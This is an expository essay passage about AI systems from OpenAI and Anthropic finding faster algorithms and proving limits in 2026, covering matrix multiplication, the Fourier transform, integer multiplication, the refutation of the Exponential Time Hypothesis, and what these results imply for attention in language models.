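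The argument from maintenance also assumes that changing an existing system takes less work than starting again. When the satellites' orbit changed, the NASA team did not need to modify its four-arm antenna, because it could evolve a new one within a month. Replacing a leading AI model takes far more computing power, so its makers have good reason to keep reusable parts. They would have less reason to do so if AI designers greatly reduced the computing power needed for training.

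## Algorithms believed optimal until AI improved them

Theorists sometimes claim that an algorithm can't be improved, a claim engineers rarely make about antennas or detectors. By 2026, some of these claims had stood for decades. In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found faster algorithms for several problems whose known methods most researchers had thought nearly unbeatable. The systems also proved that some of the new speeds can't be improved, which makes it possible to check which computational limits were real.

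### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries in the answer is a sum of n products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes fewer. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method needs eight block products, while Strassen's needs seven and some extra additions. When his method is also used to multiply the blocks, and then their blocks, doubling n increases the number of multiplications sevenfold instead of eightfold, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807.

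Theorists call the smallest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. According to Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached 2.376 in 1990, and 34 more years of work reduced it only to 2.3713. In Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024), François Le Gall called the gains since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

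Few people thought ω was really 2.37, though. It can't be below 2, because the product has n² entries, and Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that it was exactly 2.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an internal AI model's proof that ω is at most 2.25. The proof covered only matrices of complex numbers, and it showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) soon extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm for integers.

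Pass's algorithm gets c + 2 results from c multiplications of polynomials. Suppose the polynomial A has to multiply P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. The algorithm multiplies A by differences such as P₁ − zP₂ and P₂ − zP₃, where z is the polynomials' variable. When it shifts the results and adds them up, the middle terms cancel, leaving only the first product and a shifted copy of the last. The gap between those two has room for part of one more product. Repeating the trick in many variables, and using it to shrink the matrices in every direction, gives any exponent above

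(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already better than the previous record. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 2.25 as c grows.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's method can't give an exponent below 2.25, but a different method might still have reached 2. On November 24 OpenAI ruled this out for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of gates that add, subtract, multiply or divide. Over every field, such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions to multiply two n-by-n matrices, even if additions aren't counted. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the computer-checked version of the proof leaves out division and establishes the exponent, not the exact count.

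The proof works by contradiction. A method that beat 2.25 could be applied repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the items in a list are different, until they were smaller than another theorem allows. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this other theorem settled a separate open question about circuits, and that two outside mathematicians were the first to notice.

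The bound applies to arithmetic circuits, which can only combine whole numbers or other field elements and can't operate on their digits. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), expects the same bound to hold for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, but notes that nobody has proved it.

### Why chips may keep the old method

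Language models often use matrices with about 4,096 rows. The multiplication counts below are for matrices of that size and assume that each fast method's hidden constant is 1.

| Method | Exponent | Multiplications for n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 69 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 14 billion |
| Best in 2024 | 2.3713 | 370 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 134 million |
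| Proven minimum | 2.25 | 67 million |

The theorem therefore allows about a thousandfold saving over the ordinary method at this size. No known algorithm comes near that, because their constant factors are larger than 1. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning it is faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice. To beat the ordinary method on matrices with 4,096 rows, its constant would have to be below 512. If the constant were a million, it would be faster only on matrices with more than 100 million rows, and each matrix would fill at least 10 petabytes at one byte per entry.

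Strassen's method has small constant factors, but it moves more data than the standard method. One round of it on 4,096-row matrices of 8-bit numbers saves an eighth of the multiplications, or about 4 microseconds on Google's Ironwood chip at peak speed. It also requires 18 additions of blocks with 2,048 rows. If the chip reads the blocks from main memory and writes the sums back, each addition moves at least 12.6 million bytes, and all 18 take about 31 microseconds. That is close to a worst case, since good software can keep many blocks on the chip. As matrices get larger, the time saved also grows faster than the time added, so even in this case one round would save time overall above about 34,000 rows.

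The chip's grid of multipliers reuses each fetched number hundreds of times, while adding matrices uses each number only once. So a lower exponent for matrix multiplication does not by itself give chip designers a reason to abandon the grid. A practical method with far fewer multiplications might give them one, because moving data would then take up an even larger share of the time and energy.

### The Fourier transform and long multiplication

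The discrete Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of N frequencies. Calculating each frequency separately takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N operations, and for 60 years nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described as faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". The full answer came on November 24. It applies to linear circuits, which Maier (2026) describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Each gate in a linear circuit forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the weights can be any constants. The smallest such circuit that can transform N values has about N√(log N) gates, to within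 a factor of an arbitrarily small power of log N.

This bound is now proven in both directions, which limits what any designer can gain within the model. For a million samples, or about 2²⁰, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. With equally good constants, the best possible linear circuit would need between a fifth and a quarter as many operations as the old method.

Computers use the same transform to multiply very long integers. One way to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 is to add up the products of digits that belong in the same column, which gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and then carry to get 7,006,652. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) shows that a transform of each number's digits lets a computer find the column totals without multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

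In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that some method could multiply n-bit integers in about n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one in 2019, and many people thought no faster method was possible. OpenAI's method takes about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, where κ is 2^−82. Other contributors raised κ to 2^−14.38, or about 1/21,000. For numbers with a million bits, that saves 0.014% of the steps, ignoring any increase in the constant factor. Saving half would require log n to be about 2^21,000.

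Gasarch had suggested judging such limits partly by whether they look natural. He thought the exponent 2.371177 was too ugly to be the final answer, while 2.25 was pretty enough. He was right about that one, but n log n and the exponent 2 that many researchers expected for matrices are also pretty, and both turned out to be wrong.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture with the most consequences was about logic puzzles. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables makes every clause true. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. In k-SAT, each clause has up to k parts.

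Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong version, SETH, held that as k grows, no algorithm for k-SAT does much better than trying every assignment. More precisely, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

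OpenAI refuted both in October 2026 with an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in roughly

2^(C × n log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction multiplying n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2^(cn) for every c. Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterward.

Formulas must be very large before the new algorithm is faster. If C is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the new exponent is smaller than n only when √(log n) is larger than log log n. Apart from tiny formulas, this requires more than 2¹⁶ variables, or 65,536. A formula of that size would take around 2^65,536 steps with either algorithm. Halving the exponent requires 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. For 3-SAT, older algorithms take only about 1.31ⁿ steps, so the new one doesn't overtake them until around 2⁵⁵⁰ variables.

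People understood the result quickly. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). They credited themselves with the main ideas but had used ChatGPT extensively.

The algorithm doesn't speed up every hard problem. It gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, for instance, because rewriting that problem as a 3-SAT formula adds too many variables (Computational Complexity). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithm is consistent with that hypothesis.

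Many results that relied on ETH still hold under this older hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. For example, ETH implied that finding a route through every point of a flat network of n points takes about 2^√n steps, and the older hypothesis still rules out doing it in 2^(n^0.49) steps. But it is too weak to support the quadratic bounds that depended on SETH.

Two other well-known conjectures were disproved in the same month. They held that checking whether any three of n integers add up to zero requires about n² steps, and that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network requires about n³. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion integers, the first improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the constant factors are equal.

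### What the refutation means for attention

Several theorems had seemed to show that no method can calculate attention much faster than by scoring every pair of tokens. They connect logic formulas to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem, which gives two lists of N vectors of 0s and 1s and asks whether some pair, one from each list, never has a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons. A formula becomes a problem of this kind in three steps:

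1. Split the n variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(n/2) possible settings, so N is 2^(n/2).
2. For each setting, write a vector with one entry per clause: 0 if the setting already makes the clause true, and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Two vectors share no 1 exactly when their settings together make every clause true.

A method that solved the vector problem in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH ruled out for large enough k. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no method can solve the vector problem in N^(2−ε) steps, even when the vectors' length is only a multiple of log N.

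The second half of the argument turns the vectors into queries and keys. Attention multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which is also how one checks two vectors for shared 1s, and a sharp enough softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best match. A fast and accurate attention calculation could therefore find orthogonal pairs quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) used this argument to derive quadratic lower bounds from SETH.

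In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song found how large the numbers in queries and keys can get before attention becomes hard to compute quickly. They considered texts of n tokens, with about log n numbers in each query and key, and allowed only very small errors. If the numbers stay well below √(log n) in size, the attention weights are nearly even and a method exists that takes little more than n steps. If the numbers can reach about that size, no method takes substantially fewer than n² steps, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds.

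In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu extended the argument to any model that runs in less than quadratic time, whatever its design. They proved, under a similar assumption, that no such model can find the most similar pair among many documents, a task that a transformer can do. Saha and colleagues also assumed SETH in their March 2026 paper on the hardness of whole transformers.

These theorems have lost that support, but their conclusions may still be true. SETH implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture doesn't imply SETH, so it can be true even if SETH is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, writes that the conjecture remains open and that nobody knows how to get a faster orthogonal vectors algorithm from the new k-SAT algorithms. For vectors of length c log N, the best known method takes about N^(2−1/O(log c)) steps, which is barely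 better than checking every pair when c is large. The second half of the argument starts from the orthogonal vectors problem, so quadratic bounds for attention can be derived from this conjecture without SETH.

Chukhin also proved a version of the conjecture that needs no assumption. For somewhat longer vectors, fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates need close to N² gates. But these circuits lack the threshold gates that make a transformer's arithmetic possible at a fixed depth, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faster way to compute attention. The main evidence for the conjecture is now that attempts to refute it have failed, as was true of the conjecture about three integers until October.

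A faster exact method does exist when queries and keys are short. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, give an algorithm for n tokens whose running time depends on the number of entries, d, in each query:

n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))

times some smaller factors. The brackets mean rounding down. With two or three entries the time is nearly proportional to n, and with eight it is about n^1.6. Large models often use 128, which gives n^1.97. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 30% less than n², and the smaller factors would more than use up the saving.

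Engineers can also avoid the lower bounds by computing something other than attention, as state-space models do. But Alman and Yu's theorem is about what a model can do, so if its conclusion is true, these models must fail at some tasks that transformers can do.

Most of the commercial savings so far are more modest constant factors, but these matter more to an AI company than any of the new exponents. *Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* points out that Kimi Linear is still quadratic, because some of its layers keep full attention. At a million tokens, it uses a quarter of the cache memory and runs 6.3 times as fast. With 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek's sparse attention gives savings of about threefold for reading a prompt and sevenfold for writing, according to the same article.

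### How much a failed search proves

About two years before the three conjectures were disproved, Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing them. His main reason for believing the one about three integers was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which he noted was not mathematical evidence. Pope's case that few designs learn well also relies partly on failed attempts, and researchers had spent far less time on most of those than theorists had spent on matrix multiplication. The episode therefore supports those who expect AI-designed successors to be strange, because it shows that a stronger designer can succeed where people have failed for decades.

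AI's results also support the view that limits force intelligent systems into similar designs. OpenAI's AI proved that arithmetic circuits can't multiply n × n matrices in little more than n² operations, which was widely believed to be possible. No later system can do so without using a different model of computation. The faster algorithms that AI has found have not changed the design of any chip or network, and vitalik.eth judges that most, but not all, of the recent ones are galactic, meaning they are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

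These improvements aren't alien, either. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of the most abstract tools in OpenAI's proof with a variant of an idea from Coppersmith and Winograd. Pass rebuilt the method from polynomials and Strassen's block recursion. However, proofs may be easier to translate into familiar terms than trained networks, because every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones.

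Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) reports that by late November the system had received about 4,000 problems and OpenAI had published 375 series of results. Some of the unsolved problems may involve real limits, but the failures are weak evidence of that, because the published results took an average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each, and longer attempts might succeed.
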